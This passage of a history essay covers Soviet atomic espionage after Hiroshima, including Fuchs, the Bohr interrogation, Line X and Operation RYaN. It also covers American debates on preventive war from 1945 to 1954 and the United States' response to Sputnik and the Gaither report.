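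Gouzenko had exposed only part of Soviet spying in Canada. The royal commission that investigated his documents could examine only the military intelligence network in detail (Government of Canada, 1946). It found that the KGB ran a separate network, which Gouzenko believed was larger, but could not identify its members. The military network stopped work quickly. Emma Woikin, a clerk in the Canadian foreign ministry's cipher section, had been memorizing secret telegrams and writing them down at home. In mid-September her Soviet contact told her there was some trouble and they would not meet again.

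Moscow did allow exceptions. The New York station argued that it had to see Fuchs, who might soon leave for England, and his courier, Harry Gold, met him near Santa Fe on September 19. Gold found the town closely watched. Fuchs arrived late and was very nervous, for the first time since Gold had known him.

An attempt to recruit someone new went worse. In early October a physicist code-named Huron sounded out a colleague of Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. The colleague agreed that the Soviet Union should have the bomb but thought that passing secrets was too dangerous. The FBI detained Huron on October 7 and held him for three days, claiming to have mistaken him for an escaped mental patient. On October 27 Moscow suspended contact with Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass, Rosenberg and Gold.

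The shutdown began before Elizabeth Bentley, an American who had handled Soviet agents during the war, went to the FBI in New York. Her defection can therefore only have prolonged it, though it is often given as a reason for it. She began talking on November 6, according to CrimeReads, and named dozens of spies in statements that filled 115 single-spaced pages. Moscow soon learned of her defection.

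Cutting agents off also created new dangers. Bentley had exposed a man whom Gold also handled, and Moscow ordered Gold to break off contact with him. But Gold had lost his job and his Soviet payments, so he went to work for the man and revealed his real name to him. Moscow found out only in December 1946.

Even when Moscow most wanted atomic information, it could turn a source away out of caution. On August 9, 1945, Soviet military intelligence in Ottawa reported that Norman Veall, a British laboratory worker in Montreal, had asked Nunn May whether he should hand over information on the atomic bomb. Nunn May advised against it. On August 22, in a telegram that the Government of Canada reproduces, Moscow refused any contact with Veall, who carried a letter of recommendation from a Communist arrested in England. Volunteers like Hall had found it easier to get a hearing in 1944.

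### The Smyth report and Niels Bohr

The United States made some of the best information public in the Smyth report, released on August 12, 1945, six days after Hiroshima. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes it as a delicate balance between openness and secrecy. The Smyth report explained how the Americans had enriched uranium and made plutonium in graphite reactors, but left out implosion, the use of explosives to squeeze the plutonium in the bomb.

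The Smyth report was probably more useful to many Soviet engineers than anything Fuchs supplied, because they could read it. A published book could go to every factory and institute that needed it, while stolen papers had to stay within a small group. When Fuchs asked in 1949 that only reliable people see his material, his contact assured him that this was already the practice and that nothing in the copies identified him.

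In November 1945 Beria tried another way to get information without an agent inside the project. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had advised the Americans during the war and was now back in Copenhagen. He favored international exchange of scientific discoveries, and Beria hoped he would talk. *Beria's Cover Memo to Stalin on Niels Bohr* (Beria, 1945) explains the approach. Three men went to Denmark, supposedly to look for equipment the Germans had taken from Soviet laboratories. One of them, the physicist Yakov Terletsky, visited Bohr's institute on November 14 and 16 with questions that Kurchatov and other scientists had prepared. Terletsky had studied nuclear physics for less than a week, but Beria preferred a novice, who could not give away what Soviet scientists knew.

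*The Interrogation of Niels Bohr* (Wilson Center, 1945) records 22 questions and answers. Bohr said that the Americans used two enrichment methods, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation, and often combined them. Their reactors used graphite because heavy water was too expensive, and cooling them took "whole rivers". But he had never visited a plant, and when Terletsky asked for exact figures, he usually had none. He also said that the bomb did not need to compress its nuclear material, which was wrong for the plutonium bomb. Moscow already had the correct account from its spies.

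Historians disagree about what the visit achieved. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II* argues that it supplied the missing information for the Soviet bomb and cites Kurchatov's assessment as proof. *Secret files reveal plan to kidnap Bohr* (Physics World) reports that Bohr gave away only "some atomic generalities". Kurchatov's note, *Kurchatov's Evaluation of Niels Bohr's Questioning* (1945), fits the second view better. He wrote that Bohr had given definite answers about the main directions of the work and had made one remark that deserved theoretical study, but he did not say the same of the questions about physical data and constants. Bohr's confirmation that the Americans had used the methods in the Smyth report was useful, but it was hardly the missing information.

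### Fuchs in Britain, 1947–1949

By August 1946 Moscow did not know where Fuchs was. He had returned to Britain and gone to the agreed meeting place in London, but nobody was there. He then asked German Communists he knew for help, which was risky because he had access to secret work. One of them, Hanna Klopstock, met him on behalf of the KGB in July 1947. In September he met his new contact, the KGB officer Alexander Feklisov, in a London pub.

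Fuchs still had good access to secrets. At the first meeting he described American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, and in November he visited the United States with a British delegation. Over the next year and a half he handed over material on the hydrogen bomb, British reactors, plutonium separation, and the bombs that the United States tested in the Pacific in 1948. He missed his meetings in the summer of 1949, and British police arrested him the following February, after American code-breakers had found traces of him in wartime Soviet telegrams.

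The two-year gap came at a bad time for the Soviet program, which chose its bomb design, built its first reactor and started on its plutonium plant between September 1945 and September 1947. Vassiliev's notes date Fuchs's material on separating plutonium to July 1948, a few weeks after the Soviet production reactor had reached full power. The material was surely still welcome, but it would have been more useful in 1946.

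### How much time did the spies save?

Estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet atomic program run from six months to two years, according to *Soviet Atomic Program* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2014). The US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held that Fuchs alone had done more damage than any other spy in history. In 1951 it estimated that he, Greenglass, Nunn May and the physicist Bruno Pontecorvo had together advanced the Soviet program by at least 18 months. The committee had Fuchs's confession and the evidence from trials, but no Soviet records. Holloway, who had Soviet sources, has suggested that spying saved one or two years.

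The reasoning behind such figures is that a country needs both a workable design and enough plutonium or enriched uranium, so whichever comes later determines the date of the test. The Soviet Union tested its copy of the American bomb within weeks of finishing the plutonium parts, so the plutonium supply determined the date. Soviet physicists tested their own design two years later. If they could not have finished it sooner, copying saved about two years.

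They could almost certainly have finished it sooner, because they had slowed that work to concentrate on the copy, and this lowers the estimate. But espionage also helped with the plutonium, by showing Soviet scientists early on that a reactor could produce a bomb material and that graphite would work. Without that help the plutonium might have come later too, which raises the estimate. I would not trust any figure to within less than a year.

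Soviet engineers learned from espionage which plants to build and avoided some dead ends, and Fuchs's drawings showed them how to use plutonium. But they still had to overcome a shortage of uranium ore and build the plants to make plutonium. According to a Soviet informant's report in Vassiliev's notes, Oppenheimer made the same point at a breakfast with an American senator in September 1945, saying that sharing the secret of the bomb would mean helping other countries build the plants and sending them experts.

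### Line X and the Farewell documents

The KGB's Directorate T ran the largest later effort. It collected Western science and technology through officers abroad known as Line X, working from lists of what Soviet military industries wanted. This effort did not follow a revelation, since the American lead in computers and microelectronics was common knowledge by the 1970s.

Better relations with the West made Soviet spying easier, because trade and scientific exchanges brought Soviet delegations into American companies. Gus Weiss, who worked on the problem at the White House, later described a Soviet visitor to a Boeing plant who had put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. In this case spying grew as access grew, when the American lead had already been public for years.

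In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, an officer in Directorate T, began giving its documents to French intelligence, which called him Farewell. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him that July. The roughly 4,000 documents identified more than 200 Line X officers and showed what they had obtained and what they still wanted.

According to Weiss, the CIA used the shopping lists to arrange for Line X to acquire faulty computer chips, defective turbine designs and misleading plans. Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the air force, claimed that doctored software also caused a huge explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982, but no Soviet record has confirmed this. Western governments then expelled many of Line X's officers, including a large group from France in 1983. The Soviet authorities executed Vetrov in 1985.

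This kind of countermeasure can work against a spy service that cannot test everything it steals. Moscow could check its three Los Alamos sources against one another, but Line X collected far too much material to check that way.

### Operation RYaN

In May 1981 the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, announced an operation to watch for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear first strike, a surprise attack meant to destroy Soviet forces before they could respond. The operation was called RYaN, from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. Soviet leaders already knew about the weapons and wanted to find out whether the West intended to use them.

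Officers in Western capitals received lists of signs to look for, such as lights on late in government buildings and unusual blood drives. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London secretly working for the British, said he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. They reported alarming signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them, and Moscow then treated the reports as grounds for concern.

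Alongside this work, the KGB ran a computer model that compared the two superpowers using some 40,000 weighted military, economic and political factors, according to a declassified 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The model set American power at 100. Its designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to about 45. The score depended on weights that people had chosen and on data that included reports of the kind Gordievsky described, so it was less precise than it looked.

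Historians still argue about how seriously Soviet leaders took the threat, particularly during the NATO exercise Able Archer in November 1983. But RYaN shows that a government can demand far more intelligence and end up worse informed.

### Demand and access

Only the atomic case lets us test what happens after a lead is revealed. Moscow immediately wanted more intelligence. Within weeks it had issued new orders, and the other side had tightened security. By the end of October the KGB had lost contact with people who had been delivering bomb designs in June. The end of the wartime alliance also made it harder to find another source like Hall.

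The intelligence the KGB did obtain in those months came from agents it had recruited earlier, through meetings that Moscow allowed despite its own order. A rival with agents already in place may therefore do best in the first few weeks, before the holder's security improves, while one that starts recruiting only after the revelation must recruit when the holder is most alert.

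## American debates on preventive war, 1945–1954

Until August 1949 the United States could have attacked the Soviet Union without facing atomic retaliation. It held the technological lead, but in Fearon's model it was also the declining state, because a Soviet bomb would reduce what it could hope to win in a later war. Some American officers, a member of Truman's administration and the British philosopher Bertrand Russell concluded that the West should attack, or at least threaten to. Presidents Truman and Eisenhower both rejected preventive war.

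### The stockpile and the war plans

The American stockpile was small and secret. The American figures below come from the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993). The government did not release the early totals until 1993, according to *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Federation of American Scientists, 2013). The Soviet figures are estimates from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table on the website of CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition.

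| Year | American weapons | Their combined power (millions of tons of TNT) | Soviet weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35.25 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 49.95 | 50 |

CNDP and Gartner give higher American totals in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, such as 110 weapons for 1948. The official count is probably more accurate, since it comes from the government that built the bombs. In both counts, the numbers rose steeply only at the end of the monopoly. According to Norris, Cochran and Arkin, the first bomb that could be mass-produced went into production in March 1949, five months before the Soviet test.

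The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had plans for using atomic weapons. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) traces them from Pincher, a first draft written in the spring of 1946. Under Pincher, bombers based in Britain, Egypt and India would attack Soviet industry at once while the United States mobilized for an invasion in case bombing was not enough. Broiler, approved in November 1947, kept the air offensive but assumed smaller forces. In drafting Crankshaft in 1948, planners considered bombing civilians to break Soviet morale, but backed away because they didn't know whether it would work.

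In 1949 the chiefs received the Harmon Report, a study of what atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would achieve. It estimated that the attacks would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but would not break the population's will, and might strengthen it. The report still favored using the bomb early, because nothing else could do serious damage quickly. Holloway notes that the planners' next emergency war plan, Offtackle, included the report's main finding that bombing 70 cities would not defeat the Soviet Union.

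*NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council policy review of April 1950, was no more hopeful. It doubted that American bombers, even if they destroyed every target on the list, would make Moscow ask for terms or keep Soviet forces from occupying Western Europe. At most, it expected the bombing to give the United States an advantage in a long war. In the model's terms, the declining state's chance of winning now (p1) was well below what an atomic monopoly suggests, and its cost of fighting (C_D) included the loss of its European allies.

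### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States tried to end the rivalry by agreement. A committee under Dean Acheson, then second in command at the State Department, and David Lilienthal, later chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, concluded that inspectors alone could not stop a country from building bombs in secret, so an international body would have to own and run the dangerous parts of the industry, starting with the mines.

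The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations on June 14, 1946. An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all atomic activities that could lead to a bomb, license the rest and send inspectors anywhere. Countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the control system was working.

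Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first sign a treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each would punish violators under its own laws. They would arrange controls afterwards, and the veto would stay.

The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American approach at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kurchatov had started the first Soviet reactor a few days earlier. In May 1948 the commission reported that it could not get Soviet agreement and that control of atomic energy would have to wait for cooperation in other areas.

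The Baruch and Gromyko proposals each asked the other side to take the first risk. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its program while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs with no way to check what went on behind the Soviet border. The National Security Council blamed the failure mainly on the Soviet system, which it said could not survive such openness "in its present rigor", but conceded that inspection would affect the Soviet Union far more than the United States. Moscow would have seen any authority it did not dominate as an American one.

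That is an American account, written when US-Soviet relations were much worse than in 1946. But the weakness it describes would have remained even if relations had been better. Even perfect control could only give warning that a country had begun to rearm, and the length of that warning depended on how long the country would need to make a bomb. There is also little sign that Stalin would have accepted milder terms, since his crash program was already ten months old when Baruch spoke.

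### Calls for an attack before the Soviet test

Most early American advocates of preventive war were officers, and most of them argued in classified papers or military journals. Admiral Ralph Ofstie, who had helped evaluate the bombing of Japan, urged a preventive war with atomic weapons in a secret memorandum to the Navy's General Board. A 1947 article in an Air Force journal proposed sending bombers on one-way missions over the Soviet Union. Gentile thinks leaders were often cryptic about the subject because Americans held strongly to the ideal of never striking first.

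The proposal that went furthest through official channels came from the board, chaired by MIT president Karl Compton, that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini. In its final report, in December 1947, the board wrote that "offensive measures will be the only generally effective means of defense" against atomic attack. It wanted Congress to redefine aggression and require the president to order an atomic strike to prevent or hinder an enemy's attack. The Joint Chiefs sent the report to the White House with these passages in brackets, noting that such a change was a political decision for the president. They did not argue against the change, but preventive war never became official policy.

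The board's wording could cover either preemption or prevention. General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College from 1947, went much further. In a report on the bombing of Japan, he had argued that an enemy commits an overt act of war by building a force intended for America's eventual destruction. By that standard, an American attack could count as defensive even if the Soviet Union had only built a factory for such a force.

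The best-known civilian in these debates was the philosopher Bertrand Russell, and scholars still disagree about what he advocated. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes a call to attack at once from an ultimatum, under which the West would attack only if Moscow rejected international control of atomic energy. He also asks whether Russell expected the ultimatum to work.

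Perkins argues that Russell publicly favored an ultimatum from 1945 to 1947 and thought it would succeed. In December 1947 Russell told the Royal Empire Society that a Western alliance should invite Russia to join on its terms or face war, and he was "inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce". But in May 1948, after a Communist coup in Czechoslovakia, he wrote privately to an American correspondent, Walter Marseille, that Communism "must be wiped out" and that he did not think the Russians would yield without war.

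That November, at Westminster School in London, a questioner asked Russell about Britain's chances of surviving another war. He saw three possibilities if Russian policy did not change: war before Russia had atomic bombs, a far bloodier war afterwards, or submission. He dismissed submission and said that the choice between the other two was clear. Newspapers reported this as a call for war. In *Lord Russell's Address*, a statement to The Times, Russell (1948) denied having urged immediate war and said he had argued only that the democracies should be prepared to use force if Russia refused all compromise.

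The meeting's organizer disagreed. In a letter to The Spectator headed *Philosophic doubt* (Sibthorp, 1970), he confirmed that Russell had advocated an attack and recalled how hard it had been to explain this away to the press. Perkins is right that Russell attached a condition, but an audience told that war now is plainly better than war later would understandably take it as advice.

Russell faced minor consequences for his views on preventive war. In November 1950 the Cambridge University Labour Club voted 28 to 8 to condemn them as incompatible with being its president, as Bone records in *Two Letters on Preventive War, 1950–51*. In 1953 Russell called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". In 1959 he told the BBC that it was entirely true that he had once advocated preventive war, and that he did not repent of it.

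In that interview Russell also said that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to have the bluff called. That risk was the main practical objection to an ultimatum. Stalin was determined not to look intimidated, so he might well have refused. Washington would then have had to fight a war its planners did not expect to win quickly. The National Security Council stated in 1950 that the United States was not prepared to use its atomic superiority to coerce the Soviet Union into agreements.

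Perkins also writes that the US Department of Defense advocated preventive war from 1946 to 1950, and cites Broiler as an example. This is an overstatement, because planning an early air offensive does not amount to deciding to start the war. The plans Gentile describes set out how the services meant to fight, including a retreat to the Rhine under Soviet attack.

### Detecting the Soviet test

On September 3, 1949, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters. On September 9 the CIA director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent Truman a memorandum reporting "abnormal radio-active contamination" in the North Pacific, but he could not yet say what had caused it. The National Security Archive later published the memorandum.

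Chemists then worked out the cause from the dust. An atomic explosion produces dozens of radioactive substances that decay at different rates, so their proportions show roughly when it happened. These proportions also distinguish a bomb from other sources, such as a leaking reactor. *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* (Burr, 2009) describes how the Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and scientific intelligence staff did the work together. They had little other evidence because a wider network that would add seismic and acoustic sensors was not yet in place.

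Truman announced the finding on September 23 in *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (Truman, 1949). He spoke of "an atomic explosion" and said his government had always expected other nations to develop atomic energy, but he did not explain how he knew about the explosion. According to the History News Network, the White House wanted to preempt a triumphant announcement from Moscow, and Soviet leaders were shocked that the Americans could detect a test at all.

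The Americans were just as surprised by the date. According to the National Security Archive, the CIA had estimated in 1948 and 1949 that mid-1953 was the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, though mid-1950 was possible. The agency's analysts were preoccupied with Soviet intentions and gave the nuclear question little attention.

### The hydrogen bomb and NSC 68

The United States responded to losing its atomic monopoly much as Stalin had responded to Hiroshima, by building weapons. The immediate question was whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to fuse light atoms and can be a thousand times as powerful as an atomic bomb.

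At the end of October 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. They thought the weapon had no reasonable use except against large cities. Six of them wrote that it might become a weapon of genocide and should never be built. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it evil in any light and suggested that the United States invite other countries to join in a pledge not to develop it. The advisers also argued that even if American restraint did not stop the Soviet Union from building and using such a bomb, the United States could retaliate well enough with the atomic bombs it already had.

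Truman turned to a special committee of Lilienthal, Acheson, now secretary of state, and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson. Lilienthal had serious doubts, but the committee recommended finding out whether the weapon was feasible. On January 31, 1950, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*, Truman ordered its development and a review of American strategy. In the best-known account of the meeting, he asked whether the Russians could build it, was told they could, and said he therefore had no choice.

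The review became NSC 68. Its main author was Paul Nitze, Acheson's head of policy planning. According to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, Nitze thought war was considerably more likely than it had been the previous autumn. NSC 68 compared four courses: carrying on as before, withdrawing to the Western Hemisphere, going to war, and building up rapidly.

NSC 68, a policy paper written for the National Security Council in 1950, set out the case for preventive war. Supporters argued that the Soviet Union was in effect already at war with the West and that only war would make the free countries mobilize their resources. The paper called the second point "a powerful argument in the light of history". It still rejected war, partly because bombing would probably not make Moscow surrender. It also said that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant and that responsibility for it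 would be "morally corrosive". Even after a victory, the United States would have to try to build a stable order among people who doubted that its war had been just.

The paper did allow for preemption. It called for American forces to be ready to strike, if possible, before a Soviet attack landed, provided the attack was demonstrably under way or imminent.

NSC 68 estimated that by 1954 the Soviet Union would be able to damage the United States severely in a surprise attack. It also warned that two large atomic arsenals might be "an incitement to war" if one side thought it could disarm the other. Taken alone, this reasoning favors attacking before 1954, but Nitze's group wanted to push the dangerous date back by rearming. They pointed out that the United States spent about 6 percent of its national product on the military, against 14 percent in the Soviet Union, and that in an emergency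 the United States could devote more than half of its output to defense, foreign aid and investment.

Truman did not act on NSC-68's recommendation until North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. He then approved the paper and tripled the defense budget. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* credits events in Korea with making the paper a foundation of American strategy. In the model, rearmament raised p2, the American chance of winning later, and so weakened the reason to fight now.

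### The public argument of 1950

The Korean War also brought public calls for preventive war. On August 25, 1950, Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said at the Boston naval shipyard that Americans should become "aggressors for peace" and pay any price for peace, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". He compared this with the American Revolution, which the patriots had also started. The administration disowned the speech within a day or so, but Matthews kept his post until the following summer, when he became ambassador to Ireland.

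General Anderson fared worse. In an interview a few days after the speech, he offered to "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week" if someone gave him the order. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force's chief of staff, removed him from the Air War College. Anderson had been teaching much the same thing there for three years, so he lost the post mainly for saying it in public.

In a broadcast about Korea on the evening of September 1, Truman (1950) settled the government's public position on preventive war, calling it "the weapon of dictators". The Wanganui Chronicle's *No War Unless Russia Wills* (1950) carried the passage in New Zealand. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech, Truman also ruled out appeasement and planned to mobilize at least three million men.

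Many Americans sided with Matthews, including a man in New York who sent him a marching song. Pace finds in *What Are We Waiting For* that his supporters' letters showed great confidence in the atomic bomb but little idea of how many bombs the country had or how hard it would be to deliver them.

Time's *Background For War* (1950) gave a better-informed version of the argument. American superiority in atomic weapons would never be greater, and once the Soviet Union had a couple of hundred bombs, it could destroy the centers of American industry. But Anderson could only have meant destroying the factories, because he had no way to destroy bombs that the Soviet Union had already built and hidden. Time guessed that there were between 10 and 60 of them. Meanwhile, the Red Army would take Western Europe, which was worth more to Moscow than anything the bombers could destroy.

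By a later estimate, the Soviet Union had five bombs in 1950, and it could have delivered them to American cities only on one-way flights or by smuggling them into harbors on merchant ships. Ignorance of this favored restraint, because Americans who believed that dozens of bombs were hidden somewhere in the Soviet Union had a good reason not to attack its factories.

### Eisenhower, 1953–1954

When Dwight Eisenhower took office in January 1953, the United States had far more nuclear weapons than it had under Truman in 1949. CNDP gives 2,063 American weapons for 1954 and 150 Soviet ones. But the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, and Eisenhower wanted to know how far its thermonuclear work had progressed. Lewis Strauss, the new chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, answered his questions on September 17 in *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower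 on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities* (Strauss, 1953).

Nine days earlier, Eisenhower himself had raised preventive war in a memorandum to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. He wrote that if the arms race went on indefinitely, its cost would drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, the government would have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the most favorable moment. This is the declining state's reasoning, although Eisenhower was describing a possibility and did not recommend preventive war.

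In the spring of 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the United States consider deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet thermonuclear threat became too great. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff, objected that this went against the country's founding principles.

Eisenhower worried about what would follow a victory. That June he asked senior officers what they would do with a ruined territory from the Elbe to Vladivostok, full of starving people and without a government. In August he told reporters that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed a preventive war. The administration's next statement of basic security policy, completed that winter, rejected both preventive war and acts intended to provoke war.

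### Why the United States held back

The shortage of bombs is a good explanation for why the United States did not launch a preventive war in the first years after 1945. With 13 weapons in 1947, it could not have carried out even the attack on 70 cities that its own experts later judged insufficient. But a shortage does not account well for Eisenhower's rejection of preventive war in 1954, when the arsenal was more than a hundred times as large.

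Overestimates of how long the Soviet Union would take to build a bomb help to explain why so few people in government felt any urgency while an attack might still have prevented it, before September 1949. A president who expected a Soviet bomb in 1953 could put off the decision. But public calls for war were loudest a year after the Soviet test, when nobody could still think the bomb was years away.

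Moral objections are harder to weigh, because officials had good reason to profess them even if they did not hold them. Truman wrote in his memoirs that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace", but Gentile warns against reading the later language of deterrence back into the 1940s, when planners thought mainly about winning. Those planners regarded the suffering of Soviet civilians as a bonus, so their moral objection was to striking first, not to bombing cities. Still, the objection kept preventive war out of public speeches until 1950 and led to Anderson losing his post. It also mattered in private. NSC 68, a secret paper with no public to impress, said that the moral and political arguments were enough to rule out an attack.

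The Soviet army in Europe was probably the main military reason against preventive war. Early postwar American studies concluded that it could overrun much of Western Europe, and the same fear appears in NSC 68 and Time magazine. Atomic bombs did not remove that threat, because even a successful air offensive would have worked too slowly to save the countries the United States was trying to protect.

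By the time the United States had enough bombs to change this calculation, the Soviet Union had bombs too. According to official figures, the American stockpile first passed 100 weapons in 1949, the year the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

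## American mobilization after Sputnik, 1957–1961

On October 4, 1957, Radio Moscow announced that the Soviet Union had put a satellite into orbit. The United States was now the rival, and it learned of the Soviet lead from the Soviets themselves. Sputnik weighed 184 pounds and did little except send out radio beeps. But it was launched on the R-7, a rocket that Soviet engineers had designed to drop a nuclear warhead on the United States. Over the next four years the Americans set up two agencies, put money into science and education, and began building a missile force far larger than the Soviet one.

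### What Sputnik proved

Sputnik proved that the Soviet Union had a rocket powerful enough to reach the United States. Moscow had announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August, but some Americans had not believed it. Sputnik II, launched on November 3 with a dog on board, weighed 1,121 pounds, which removed most of the remaining doubt.

A satellite in orbit did not prove that the Soviet Union had a usable weapon. *Response to Sputnik*, a chapter of a history of NASA, overstates the evidence when it treats the orbit as proof that Soviet engineers had mastered guidance, the last ingredient of an ICBM. Sputnik's height varied between 143 and 584 miles, and the launch would still have been a triumph in a somewhat different orbit, whereas a warhead has to come down near its target. It also has to survive its fall through the atmosphere, and in the August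 test the dummy warhead broke up on the way down. According to *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a 2024 book chapter on President Eisenhower's response, Soviet missile guidance lagged behind American guidance. The R-7 was so powerful partly because everything Soviet engineers launched was heavy, since they couldn't yet make light alloys and small instruments.

Many Americans drew much wider conclusions from Sputnik. Senator Stuart Symington called the satellite more proof of growing Communist superiority in missiles and blamed Eisenhower's budget cuts. The New York Post saw evidence of poor planning, faulty education and a nation better at making washing machines than sputniks. By January 1958 Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic Senate majority leader, was telling colleagues that whoever won the race for space would have total control over the earth.

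The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told the New York Times that the United States could not have an ICBM, since otherwise it would easily have launched a satellite. He was right that no American ICBM was ready, but the lack of a satellite did not prove it. The United States had kept its satellite program, Vanguard, separate from its military missiles so that it could share the results openly and avoid slowing the missile work. In September 1956 an Army rocket had climbed to 682 miles, high enough to release a satellite. Four days after Sputnik, Deputy Defense Secretary Donald Quarles told Eisenhower that the Army could have put a satellite into orbit a year or more earlier.

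### What Eisenhower knew

Eisenhower's advisers had expected a Soviet satellite. At a National Security Council meeting on October 10, 1957, CIA director Allen Dulles recalled a November 1956 estimate that Moscow could launch one any time after November 1957 (National Security Council 1957). Sputnik came only about a month before that date. Deputy Defense Secretary Donald Quarles conceded, however, that Soviet rocketry was more advanced than the government had thought.

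Eisenhower also had photographs from U-2 spy planes, which had been flying over the Soviet Union since 1956 at about 70,000 feet and could photograph a strip 125 miles wide and 3,000 miles long. The pictures showed that Soviet ICBMs were still in early testing and that nobody was preparing to deploy them. This was good evidence about the test sites, but the U-2 made only about two dozen flights over the Soviet Union in four years and left much of the country unseen, so Eisenhower had to use his judgment about the rest. *Sputnik and the Race for Space* slightly overstates his certainty when it concludes that he knew the Soviet Union was at most a few months ahead.

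Eisenhower also had reasons for calm that were unrelated to the U-2. A White House (1957) memorandum of November 4 records him saying that aircraft would remain the main means of destruction for another five years, during which the United States could strike the heavier blow. American bases surrounded the Soviet Union, so an attacker would have to hit many places at once. He thought the critical period would begin about five years later, if the United States did not keep up its efforts. He also worried that permanent emergency spending would bring government controls and turn the country into a "garrison state".

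Eisenhower saw an advantage in Sputnik. The Air Force was already working on a satellite to photograph the Soviet Union from space, and nobody knew whether other countries would accept such flights. Sputnik set a precedent by passing over almost every country without drawing a protest.

Allen Dulles suggested telling the public that American planes could photograph the Soviet Union. Eisenhower refused because he did not want to endanger the flights. But Soviet radar had tracked the U-2 flights from the beginning, and Moscow had protested privately in 1956. The secrecy kept the facts from American voters more than from the Soviet government, and Eisenhower had to ask people to trust him without being able to tell them why.

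Yanek Mieczkowski, cited in *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, argues that most Americans did not panic, although historians used to describe the public mood as mass hysteria. In his view, politicians, journalists, defense companies and scientists hoping for grants created the crisis. A survey by the pollster Claude Robinson supports him. Of those polled, 95 percent had heard of Sputnik, but 40 percent had not given it serious thought, and 80 percent believed that the United States was at least even with the Soviet Union or would soon catch up. Eisenhower's approval fell from 79 percent in January 1957 to 57 percent in November, but Robinson concluded that it had declined in the summer and that Sputnik had not lowered it further.

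### The Gaither report

A secret report, commissioned before Sputnik, added to the alarm. In April 1957 the government had ordered a study of a $40 billion plan for shelters against nuclear attack. Rowan Gaither, chairman of the board of RAND, led the panel until he fell ill, and Robert Sprague, an electronics manufacturer, took over. More than ninety people contributed, and their work went far beyond shelters. The panel presented its report on November 7, four days after the launch of Sputnik II. The text is in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976).

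The panel estimated that Soviet military spending already equaled American spending and might reach twice the American level within ten years. Its most urgent worry was the vulnerability of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the bomber force meant to deter an attack. It warned that by 1959 Soviet ICBMs might be able to destroy almost all of SAC on the ground.

The panel wanted the first American ICBM force to have 600 missiles instead of 80. It also wanted 240 intermediate-range missiles instead of 60, and three times as many submarines carrying the new Polaris missile. These and other measures to protect and strengthen the striking force would cost $19 billion over five years. Air defenses, missile defenses and fallout shelters would cost another $25 billion. The entire defense budget was then $38 billion a year.

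The panel admitted that it had too few solid facts about Soviet capabilities, and it filled some of the gaps with inference. It noted, for example, that the Soviet Union had recently built few long-range bombers. This could have meant that Moscow was spending less on attacking the United States, but the panel thought it more likely that Moscow was shifting its effort to missiles. *Sputnik and the Race for Space* quotes another objection, from the historian David Snead, that the panel never considered how likely the Soviet Union was to risk an attack.

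Eisenhower thanked the panel and rejected most of the program. At the November 7 meeting of the National Security Council (1957), he said that a group in the Kremlin would probably adopt all of it, whatever the effect on the people, but that he could not. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet Union had made its greatest gains between 1945 and 1950, when American military superiority was at its height. He concluded that more weapons would not be enough to win the cold war and that spending too much on them could lose it. He also thought the United States would lose its European allies if it built a large shelter program, because they could not afford one.

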